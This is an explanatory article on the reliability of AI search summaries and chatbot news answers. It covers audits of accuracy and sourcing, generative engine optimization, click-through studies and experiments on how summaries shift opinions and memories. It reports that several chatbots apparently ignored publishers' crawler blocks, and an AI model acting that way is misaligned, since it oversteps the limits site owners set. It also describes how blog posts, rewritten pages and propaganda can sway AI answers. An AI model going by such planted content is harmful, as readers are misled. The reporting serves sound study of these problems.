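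Broadcasters grading answers about their own reporting can catch omissions that few ordinary readers would notice. When Copilot summarized the effort to raise a sunken yacht, reviewers at the Italian broadcaster Rai noticed that it had left out the death of a diver, which had delayed the work. But broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the report calls on regulators to act, so reviewers may have been inclined to treat doubtful cases as serious. Because they didn't know which assistant had written each answer, they couldn't favour one over another, but they could still judge all of them harshly. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, which may partly reflect how strict the reviewers were.

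The study also didn't compare the answers with ones written by people, so it can't show whether a journalist with the same few minutes would have done better. Every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few members of the public would include that instruction, and the EBU suspects it led Gemini to name broadcasters as sources without linking to them.

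The EBU doesn't seem to have published a later round. It said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still relying on the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other groups have run newer tests. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that can get the facts right but fail on context and judgment. This suggests that missing context is still a problem in newer assistants, but the audits didn't repeat the EBU's questions, so their results can't extend its series.

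### Google's AI Overviews

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, because they often didn't appear for its questions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied them on a larger scale, running 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

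The researchers used a language model to split 7,491 of the Overviews into 98,020 claims and to look for each claim in the full text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

| Result of the check | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
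| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The paper labels a claim "omitted" when it appears in the Overview but no cited page mentions it. The label is confusing because it sounds as if the Overview left something out.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers didn't read pages on social media and video sites, so they would have counted a claim that came from a YouTube video as unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim that might have come from them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. It could be slightly lower still, because weather pages and school-closure notices often changed after Google wrote the Overview and before the researchers read them. Overviews about health did best, with 94.8% of claims supported, but there were only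 74 of these Overviews.

Even a low rate of unsupported claims can affect most answers, because an Overview contains about 13 claims on average. In 58% of the Overviews, at least one claim lacked support. Another analysis may appear so much worse because it counted whole answers rather than single claims. Oumi, an AI company, checked 4,326 searches for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 91% of the Overviews were correct, but for 56% of the correct ones the linked pages didn't confirm the answer. The earlier version of the system was correct less often, at 85%, but only 37% of its correct answers had this problem.

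Google said that Oumi's study had "serious holes". Its main objection, TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports, was that the test questions came from an OpenAI benchmark that contains errors. Those errors are a reason to doubt the 91% figure, but they have less bearing on whether the links support the answers. Google has also argued in court that it warns users about possible errors and that they can check the answers. But a Munich court held it liable for false claims in Overviews, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

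### Are the Overviews' sources better or worse?

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 31.5% of the sites that AI Overviews cited were among the first five ordinary results for the same search, and 29.8% were nowhere on the first page, although Google says that Overviews rest on "top web results". Someone who scrolled down to the ordinary results would therefore miss some of the sources Google used, and many of the best-ranked results might have played no part in the Overview.

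Different sources aren't necessarily worse ones. Xu and colleagues scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a scale that combines several expert and public ratings (Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407). The paper's abstract says that Overviews cite more credible sites than the ordinary results do, but this depends on how far down the page one looks:

| Ordinary results included | Average credibility of the Overviews' sources | Average credibility of the ordinary results |
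|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The Overviews' figure changes slightly because each row includes only searches for which both sides had at least one scored site.)

The first pages in the study had about 32 links each, and half of them led to social media and similar sites. Few people look at all 32. For someone who would have clicked one of the top results, the Overview's sources are slightly less credible on average, though most of these differences are small. The 30% of Overview sources that were missing from the first page scored a little higher than those that also appeared there.

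Earlier research reached less favourable conclusions. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Aral and colleagues in which the Overviews' sources were less credible than ordinary results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, cites another in which Overviews relied more on posts by ordinary users. The studies used different searches and measures of quality, and Google changed the product in between. *Does the Citation Matter?* also notes that the choice of sources is especially important in medicine because Google's ordinary search applies strict criteria to health information and favours academic and government sites over commercial ones. A separate way of picking sources could bypass that protection.

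There is a similar disagreement about how varied the sources are. InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026) reports that European telecoms regulators warn in a draft report that AI answers may concentrate attention on relatively few sources. But in the audit, the five most-cited sites accounted for 20% of the Overviews' citations, while the five most frequent sites in ordinary results accounted for 47% of the links. Overviews as a whole draw on a wide range of sites, but each reader sees only one Overview, which combines a median of eight sources.

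### What makes a model prefer one page to another

Once several pages have reached the model, it may still rely on some more than others. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models pairs of real web pages that disagreed about a controversial question, and recorded which page's answer each model adopted. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question. Features that people often take as signs of reliability, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little influence. If this applied to the migraine drug, the model would also favor the manufacturer's page, for much the same reason that the page came first in the search.

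The models in that study are now several generations old. The audit of AI Overviews suggests that a company can make up for such a weakness by filtering sources for quality before the model reads them, since the Overviews cited social media and similar sites much less than the ordinary results did. Other tools may filter less. In the EBU study, the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that assistants often presented blogs and social media posts alongside established news organizations, with no sign that some were more credible than others.

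In May 2026, Forum AI reported that four leading chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* gives rates of 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. These figures need some care because Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Also, citing RT is reasonable in an answer that explains what the Russian government claims, but a problem in one that presents the claim as independent reporting.

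When suggesting academic references, models may favor papers that are already highly cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba and colleagues removed the references from computer science papers and asked models to fill them in. The real papers they suggested tended to have more citations than the original references. The models didn't search for sources, so the result may not carry over to tools that do. If it does, researchers who use such tools will cite famous papers even more often, and later models will learn from those citations.

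The search step can also favour text written by AI. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite human texts without changing their meaning, then put both versions into one collection. Search programs that use embeddings tended to rank the rewritten version higher. If current systems behave the same way, a site that uses AI to reword a newspaper's article could push the original out of the top results, and the reader would see a link to the copy.

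### Writing to be cited

Companies have long adapted their websites to rank well in search engines, and they now also try to get AI systems to cite them, a practice often called *generative engine optimization*. Aggarwal and colleagues named it in *GEO* (2024). They rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured how much of an AI answer then cited each page, giving more weight to text near the start of the answer. Adding quotations, statistics or references to other sources worked best, raising a page's visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing pages with keywords, an old search-engine trick, did little good.

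This is compatible with the finding by Wan and colleagues that references hardly matter, because they measured which of two opposing answers a model accepted, while Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of an answer cited a page. A page full of figures gives the model more to quote, even if it doesn't change the conclusion.

An answer has limited space, so making one site more visible can make another less visible. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all the pages for a question, pages ranked fifth in the search became 115% more visible on average, while those ranked first became 30% less visible. That could help a small clinic with good information compete with a large commercial site, but it could equally help a supplement seller. Statistics make a page more useful if they are accurate and representative, but a seller can choose only the favourable ones.

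Very little effort may be enough to influence an answer on a subject that few people write about. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) reports that people can sway AI Overviews with their own blog posts, and mentions a BBC podcast host who did so.

Governments have tried something similar with propaganda, so far with limited success. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. They exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than traditional search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. A list of ordinary links is also a selection, and not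 always a better one. But journalists and fact-checkers had already examined these stories. A chatbot would have more trouble rejecting a false claim that nobody has refuted, because a search would find only the pages that make it.

News publishers often have a reason to keep AI systems away from their pages. More than half of the pages that AI Overviews cited in the audit by Xu and colleagues carried advertising, which earns money only if people visit. Many publishers therefore block AI crawlers, although the Tow Center found that several chatbots seemed to ignore such requests. At the time of the audit, the only controls that kept a publisher's pages out of Overviews also affected how they appeared in ordinary search. The manufacturer of the migraine drug would want AI systems to read its whole website. If careful publishers block AI systems and sellers don't, the available evidence will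 favor the sellers before any model summarizes it. The EBU's figures don't capture this effect, because the broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted their blocks for the test.

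## Do readers open the originals?

Readers could catch many of these distortions by opening the sources, and AI answers in search results usually link to some of them. The best-known evidence on how often people follow the links is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). It uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches. The researchers ran the same searches again in April to see which ones produced an AI summary, and 18% did. They then looked at what each person had done straight after seeing the results page:

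| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most of the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't among the results. The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew recorded only the first three links in each summary and only the next page each person visited. "Ended the session" is also a broad category, since it includes anyone who left the browser for five seconds.

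The table can't show how much of the difference the summaries caused, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click through to it with or without a summary, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg might have left without clicking even before AI summaries existed.

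A later Pew study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), tried to allow for this by controlling for the length and wording of searches and for each person's habits. People were still less likely to click a result when there was a summary, though the researchers don't claim that the summary was the cause. The gap was smaller for longer searches. Their coefficients imply that a summary lowered the odds of a click by about 46% for a three-word keyword search, but by only about 21% for a full question of ten words. The second figure is rough, because some of the coefficients behind it could be due to chance, but it matters here because someone who types a full question is more likely to be weighing something up.

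People also open sources for reasons other than checking a claim, such as finding a recipe or a photograph, and they may read only the first paragraph. Before AI summaries, people usually read about a subject by opening a page. The fall in clicks therefore shows that people have less contact with sources, but it doesn't show that they used to verify what they read and have stopped.

### Google's objection

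Google called the Pew study's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative of Google's traffic, in a statement quoted by PPC Land. Google's head of search, Reid, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. She added that "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly return to Google, had risen slightly. She gave no figures for either claim.

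Both sides could be right. If a reader used to open 40 pages from 100 searches and now opens 40 from 150, Google sends out as many clicks as before, but she opens fewer pages per search. Publishers care about the total, while the quality of her judgments depends more on the number per search.

Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* points out that Google has for years shown quick answers that make a click unnecessary, such as extracts from web pages. Pew's "without" group includes pages with these features, so the study doesn't show whether AI summaries keep people from the sources more than the older features did.

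### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, chose at random who would see the summaries, so that differences between searches wouldn't distort the comparison. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the US installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

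Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. For these searches, the two groups compare as follows:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

When Google had no Overview to show, the groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. In a later analysis, Agarwal and Sen estimated the fall in clicks at 39.8%, close to the 38% in the first draft.

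The group without Overviews provides the baseline that Pew's data lacked. Out of every 100 searches, 46 led to at least one outside website when the Overview was hidden, and 28 did when it was visible. The Overview therefore stopped about four in ten of the searches that would have reached a source, but 54 of every 100 would not have reached one anyway. Similarly, a June 2024 SparkToro study cited by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, found that 58.5% of US Google searches ended without a click to the open web. Many people were already judging from headlines and two-line extracts, and AI summaries have made this more common.

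People whose Overviews were hidden said they were as satisfied with their searches as the other participants and found information as easily. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that Overviews bring users no measurable benefit. But satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people judged, because someone who never learned about the fainting in a drug trial has no reason to be dissatisfied with the summary that left it out.

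The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People may click even less on phones, where Google sometimes hides an Overview's sources until the user taps "Show more". The results are also preliminary, but *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which used a different method, points to a similar loss of visits for Wikipedia. It contrasts this with other research in which Overviews increased activity on Reddit, which they often cite.

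The links inside Overviews made up about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. That comes to about three clicks per 100 Overviews if the 8% is a share of outside clicks on pages with an Overview, or about ten if it is a share of outside clicks from all searches. Both are higher than Pew's 1%, but most readers didn't open any cited sources.

According to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid has argued that the lost clicks were mostly "bounce" clicks, in which people grab a quick fact and leave. If so, the remaining visits should be longer on average. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left immediately, so the Overviews seem to have replaced long visits as readily as short ones.

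Some of that time may go to reading the Overview itself. Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* covers US searches from February and March 2026. Among people looking for information, 45% were still active on the results page after 21 seconds if it had an Overview, compared with 22% if it didn't. The typical Overview in Pew's data had 67 words, which takes about 17 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The article suggests a different explanation, that people are comparing the listings more carefully.

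Some websites still get many visitors from AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that opted out of those features to see how many clicks it would lose. The 21% estimate is consistent with a low click rate, because a site that Google cites in a huge number of answers can get many visitors even if readers click through from only 1% of them.

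### What people say they do

People report clicking far more often than the browsing records suggest. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Of those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked its links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing data, although Reuters Institute calls the two broadly in line. Even if the 33% clicked only half the time and nobody else ever did, about 17% of answers would lead to a click.

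Some respondents probably gave the answer that sounded more responsible. Others may have remembered the searches they cared about and forgotten the trivial ones. If so, they open sources when it matters, and Pew's 1% makes readers look more careless than they are. A study could test this by comparing click rates for medical or financial questions with those for trivia.

The wording of a survey question can also produce a large gap. A 2026 GWI survey, reported in Search Engine Journal's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, found that 50% of people who use AI search daily click through to a cited source, compared with 14% of the least frequent users. The article infers that frequent users evaluate the answers more actively. But if people were recalling whether they had ever clicked, frequent users would be more likely to say yes just because they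 had seen more answers. If everyone had a 1% chance of clicking on each answer, 14% would have clicked at least once after 15 answers, and 50% after about 70.

Figures for chatbots depend on who is counted. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that only 4% of people across 27 markets always or often clicked through to news sources from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of that gap exists because only 9% used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often clicked through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure for ChatGPT from a British survey by Ipsos for a publishers' association, in which one user in four said they click through to links.

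Chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. This is encouraging, though their most common reason was still wanting more detail. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so they are judging the source from a summary too.

Some readers can't open the original because they don't have a subscription, so they have only the summary to go on, even if they distrust it. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that in a later Reuters Institute survey, from August and September 2026, 17% of people who used AI for news said they had used it in the past week to read articles behind paywalls. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people had succeeded.

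### Do unopened links make an answer more convincing?

In the 2025 survey, 20% of people who distrusted AI answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 46% of those who trusted the answers. People therefore don't seem to use the links mainly to test answers they doubt. The Reuters Institute suggests that they use the links to learn more, or that they come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources match. Distrustful people may also be skipping the AI answer and going straight to the ordinary results.

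A link may also increase trust just by being there. Pixel Envy compares the links in AI summaries to the citations at the end of a book, which show that a source exists but which hardly anyone looks up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Some of the citations were random pages unrelated to the answer. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to look, so doubt may have led them to check instead of the other way round.

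Links therefore make an answer easier for a careful reader to check, but they also make it look as if somebody has already checked it. The second effect is a problem even if every citation is accurate, because a correct link to the trial report doesn't show which parts of the report the digest left out.

### Readers whose job is to check

Professionals have stronger reasons to open the source, but they don't always do it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A search of a legal database would have exposed the fake cases. But looking up every case cited in a research memo won't reveal that the memo left out a real decision that goes against the client.

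A doctor who reviews an AI-written note straight after a consultation can compare it with her memory. This may help explain why the doctors in the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as easily as other errors. A specialist who reads the same note a month later has no memory of the consultation and may have no recording either.

Neither example shows how often professionals check in ordinary work, where time pressure may make them check less than people do in an experiment. If an ambient scribe saves a doctor five minutes per note and a thorough check takes four, a doctor who checks thoroughly saves only one minute. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only 33% of people thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. Software logs that record whether a doctor or lawyer opened the source before signing would provide a better measure.

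### When is checking worth the trouble?

Leaving a source unopened is often sensible. Checking pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the digest contains a distortion serious enough to change the reader's decision, *d* is the chance that the check would find it, *L* is the loss from deciding wrongly, and *c* is the cost of checking. For the date of the next full moon, *L* is so small that even a quick check is a waste of time.

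The woman with migraine has more at stake. Suppose a wrong decision about the drug would cost her the equivalent of 600 minutes in appointments and illness. Suppose also that among 100 digests like hers, two contain a harmful false statement, six leave out something crucial from the source they cite, and two never draw on a crucial source at all. She could check in three ways, with these invented costs and success rates:

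| Check | Cost | False statements found | Omissions found | Missing sources found | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one claim | 2 minutes | 80% | 5% | 0% | 11 minutes |
| Read the whole cited source | 15 minutes | 90% | 70% | 0% | 36 minutes |
| Read it and search for others | 40 minutes | 90% | 70% | 50% | 42 minutes |

The expected time saved is the sum of *p* × *d* × *L* over the three kinds of distortion. For reading the cited source, that is 600 × (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0), or 36 minutes. Reading it takes 15 minutes, so the net gain is 21 minutes. Looking up one claim gains 9 minutes and the full search gains 2, so reading the cited source is the best choice.

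But she has to estimate *p* from her own experience, and she is more likely to learn about false statements than omissions. She might see a wrong number corrected elsewhere, or a friend might tell her that an answer was nonsense. If a digest leaves out a side effect such as fainting and she never has it, she will probably never find out about the omission. Even if she faints, she may not connect it with a digest she read weeks earlier.

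Suppose she therefore estimates the rate of false statements correctly, at 2%, but assumes the rates of omissions and missing sources are zero. She now expects reading the whole source to save her only 600 × 0.02 × 0.9, or about 11 minutes. Reading it takes 15 minutes, so she doesn't. Looking up one claim still seems worthwhile, so she does that and finds the claim is correct. She then trusts the digest more, although her check had only a 5% chance of finding an omission.

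More experience won't correct her estimate if she keeps checking this way, because a digest looks good to her whenever she misses what it left out. Even a more thorough reader would learn slowly. Reading the whole cited source reveals a harmful distortion in 6% of these digests, so a reader who does this for 20 digests, which takes five hours, still has a 29% chance of finding nothing wrong.

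## Do AI summaries change what readers believe and decide?

Few readers open the source, so most distortions in a summary go uncorrected. These distortions may not affect what readers believe or decide, since people skim, forget, and often have firm opinions already. Researchers test for effects by randomly assigning people different texts and comparing what they think, remember or choose afterwards.

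In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately distorted the text. The results show how a given distortion affects readers, but ordinary summaries may contain fewer or milder distortions. Alessa and colleagues found that shoppers were keener to buy after reading AI summaries, but they also picked examples with extreme changes of tone.

### An ordinary summary of a strike

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) included one text that nobody had slanted on purpose. They asked 1,912 people in the US to read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a 1968 student campaign for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

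Each person read both accounts in one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia and the other three from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to write the default version as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it either liberal or conservative opinions based on survey data. All three AI versions were factually accurate.

Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether courses should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

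| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| AI, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| AI, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| AI, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.)

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. An effect of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen reader of the default AI version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference. For the liberal framing, the figure is about 58%.

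The two averages, 3.47 and 3.57, are both about halfway between moderate (3) and somewhat liberal (4), but Shu and colleagues describe the change from the first to the second as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one.

The default effect is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers divided participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default version made no significant difference in any group. This could be because smaller groups give less precise averages. If the groups were equally large and the true effect was 0.14 in each, a test within one group would detect it only about 24% of the time, and all three tests would miss it in about 44% of such experiments. However, a further analysis found moderate support for an effect of zero in every group. The effect can't be zero in all three groups and still exist for readers as a whole, so one of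 these results must be misleading, and a larger experiment could show which.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the AI version was the slanted one. If Wikipedia's account leaned conservative, a neutral summary would also leave readers more liberal than Wikipedia did. Shu and colleagues have some evidence against this: GPT-4o also tended to write liberal accounts of many similar events, even without being told to act as a historian. But they found this in one model from 2024, and newer models may lean differently or not at all.

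The deliberate framings had clearer effects. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. Conservatives therefore responded to both framings, but this doesn't mean they are easier to influence. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model may have written less persuasive text when the instruction conflicted with its own lean.

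All of these scores measure opinions. The same team examined knowledge separately in *Generating the past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). Knowledge and opinions don't have to change together. Someone could learn the facts of the Seattle strike well from a summary that also made her more sympathetic to strikes in general.

### The same search results under opposite summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, studied a more familiar setting, a page of search results. (This is not the Xu team that audited Google's AI Overviews.) In April 2025 they showed 2,004 US adults a mock page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Everyone with the same topic saw the same twelve results in random order. Four were about benefits, four about harms, and four were neutral.

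About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results, either at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to emphasize only the benefits in some summaries and only the harms in others. Everything in the summaries was already on the page, so they could influence people only by making some of the results more prominent.

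Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table gives the change compared with people who saw no summary, where a minus sign means a move against the product or practice:

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use or consume it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| View on policy | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

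People who saw the same twelve results under opposite summaries ended up with attitudes nearly 0.8 points apart. Compared with no summary, the effect size was about 0.25 in each direction, close to that of the liberal framing in the history experiment.

Participants didn't spend significantly longer on the page when it had a summary, even though the summary added 100 words, so some of them presumably read less of the results below. A summary of harms changed attitudes by about a quarter of a point more when it was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Position made no reliable difference to intentions or views on policy.

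In the same study, people who knew less about a topic were more influenced by summaries of its benefits, but not more influenced by summaries of its harms. Summaries also had a larger effect on several outcomes among people who trusted AI more. These results are less certain than the main ones because the researchers hadn't made specific predictions about them in advance, and they asked how familiar people were with the topic only after showing them the page.

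The mock page differed from a real search in several ways. Participants hadn't chosen the question and couldn't click on anything, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. Some of the results contained false claims, which the researchers corrected at the end. Most importantly, the summaries were completely one-sided by design. The experiment shows what would happen if a search engine's summaries favored one side on raw milk, but not how often real summaries are one-sided.

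### When the reader sees the reviews as well

Participants in that study could see the original results beside the summary, but they didn't have to read them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made sure that people saw both. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after seeing the seller's description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other.

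The researchers based the summaries on Amazon's own. For each one, they wrote a version by hand with the opposite verdict, changing the camera's autofocus from fast to slow, for example. They paired positive and negative summaries with positive and negative reviews in every combination.

On average, people's attitude to the product moved 0.64 points toward the summary on a five-point scale. The published regression coefficients show how much this depended on the summary's tone and position. For someone whose previous rating was average, they imply these movements:

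| | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| Summary after the reviews | 0.62 | 0.16 |

A negative summary that came first had by far the largest effect, but the scale may explain part of the difference between negative and positive summaries. Someone who has read only the seller's description may already rate the camera 4 out of 5, so the rating can rise by only one point but fall by three.

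When the AI summary contradicted the reviews, people sided with the reviews, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. A contradiction increased movement toward the reviews by 0.67 points and movement toward the summary by only 0.08. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, while the summary lost much of its influence when it came second.

This suggests that reading the originals can undo the effect of a misleading summary. But correction was unusually easy in this experiment, because the reviews were short, all four agreed, and "DO NOT BUY THIS CAMERA" plainly contradicts a favourable summary. Someone who opens a 40-page trial report after reading a summary of it might never reach the paragraph that would change her mind.

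People were poor judges of what had influenced them. They consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had moved their ratings more. The averages also hide the fact that the summary left people's ratings unchanged in roughly half of all cases.

### One-sided news that didn't seem one-sided

An omission does less harm if readers can tell that a text is one-sided, because they can then look elsewhere or discount what they read. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice one-sidedness. They took an article about US emergency managers who doubted they could rely on federal help in disasters, and had ChatGPT and Grok rewrite it in four ways. Each version had either a neutral or a highly emotional tone, and either presented both sides or promoted one view and left out or played down the opposing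 ones.

Forty-five people read each rewritten version, and another 45 read the original. They didn't yet know that AI had changed the text. They rated the article from 1 to 7:

| Version | Biased | Trustworthy | Arguments favour one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, both sides | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one side | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional, both sides | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
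| Emotional, one side | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

None of these ratings differed significantly between versions. Readers of the neutral one-sided article, which left out the other side, rated its arguments as hardly more lopsided than readers of the original rated theirs.

The rewritten articles, especially the emotional ones, did change how people felt. On a five-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to as much as 3.36, anxiety from 2.84 to 3.53 and anger from 2.93 to 3.51. A summary that uses emotional language may therefore upset readers without making them suspicious of it.

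The null result on bias deserves caution because the groups were small. A study needs about 800 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.14. The ratings were also slightly odd. On average, participants rated every version as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, which could mean that some of them chose a number around five whatever the question was. The rewritten articles they read were often shorter than the originals but less condensed than a typical digest.

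Khatiwada and colleagues then told participants about the AI and asked for new ratings. In the abstract, they report that the disclosure modestly improved trust, but in the results section they report a small fall. Participants had also seen the original article by then, so neither result isolates the effect of the disclosure.

A study by Govers and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, similarly found that AI summaries of polarized online threads led people to believe wrongly that the discussions were balanced.

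### Remembering the wrong road sign

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied summaries of an event that people had seen for themselves. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* describes the two 25-second videos they animated in the game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns right at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian, who gets up as the driver approaches. The videos differ only in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign.

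The researchers first asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarize the videos factually, in at least 300 words, and to include everything important. The 20 summaries omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central, and 19 of them didn't mention the collision. All of Gemini's summaries and 30% of ChatGPT's also contained critical inaccuracies.

The models probably left out the collision because they failed to detect it, since 300 words is plenty for 25 seconds of video. If so, the result has more to do with how they process video than with how they select what to include in a summary. Both videos showed the same accident, so other scenes might give very different figures.

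The second part of the study tested memory. People watched a video and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary that ChatGPT had helped to produce. Some read a version that correctly named a sign shown in the video, and others read one that named the wrong sign. The researchers then asked them which sign had been in the video and told them to answer from their memory of it. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the analysis included 328 people. Of those who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one.

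Assuming nobody deliberately answered against the summary, about 39 in 100 people would have answered differently had they read the other version. This effect is far larger than any of the changes of opinion above, but the researchers chose conditions that favoured it. They planted the error, asked about that detail, and had people read the summary one sentence at a time. They also waited a day or two, because later information has more influence once the original memory has faded.

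The gap between 83.6% and 44.8% combines the help from an accurate summary with the harm from a misleading one. The answers also don't show whether anyone's memory changed. A person who had never noticed the sign might trust the summary, whatever the instructions said. A court relying on that person's testimony would get the same answer either way.

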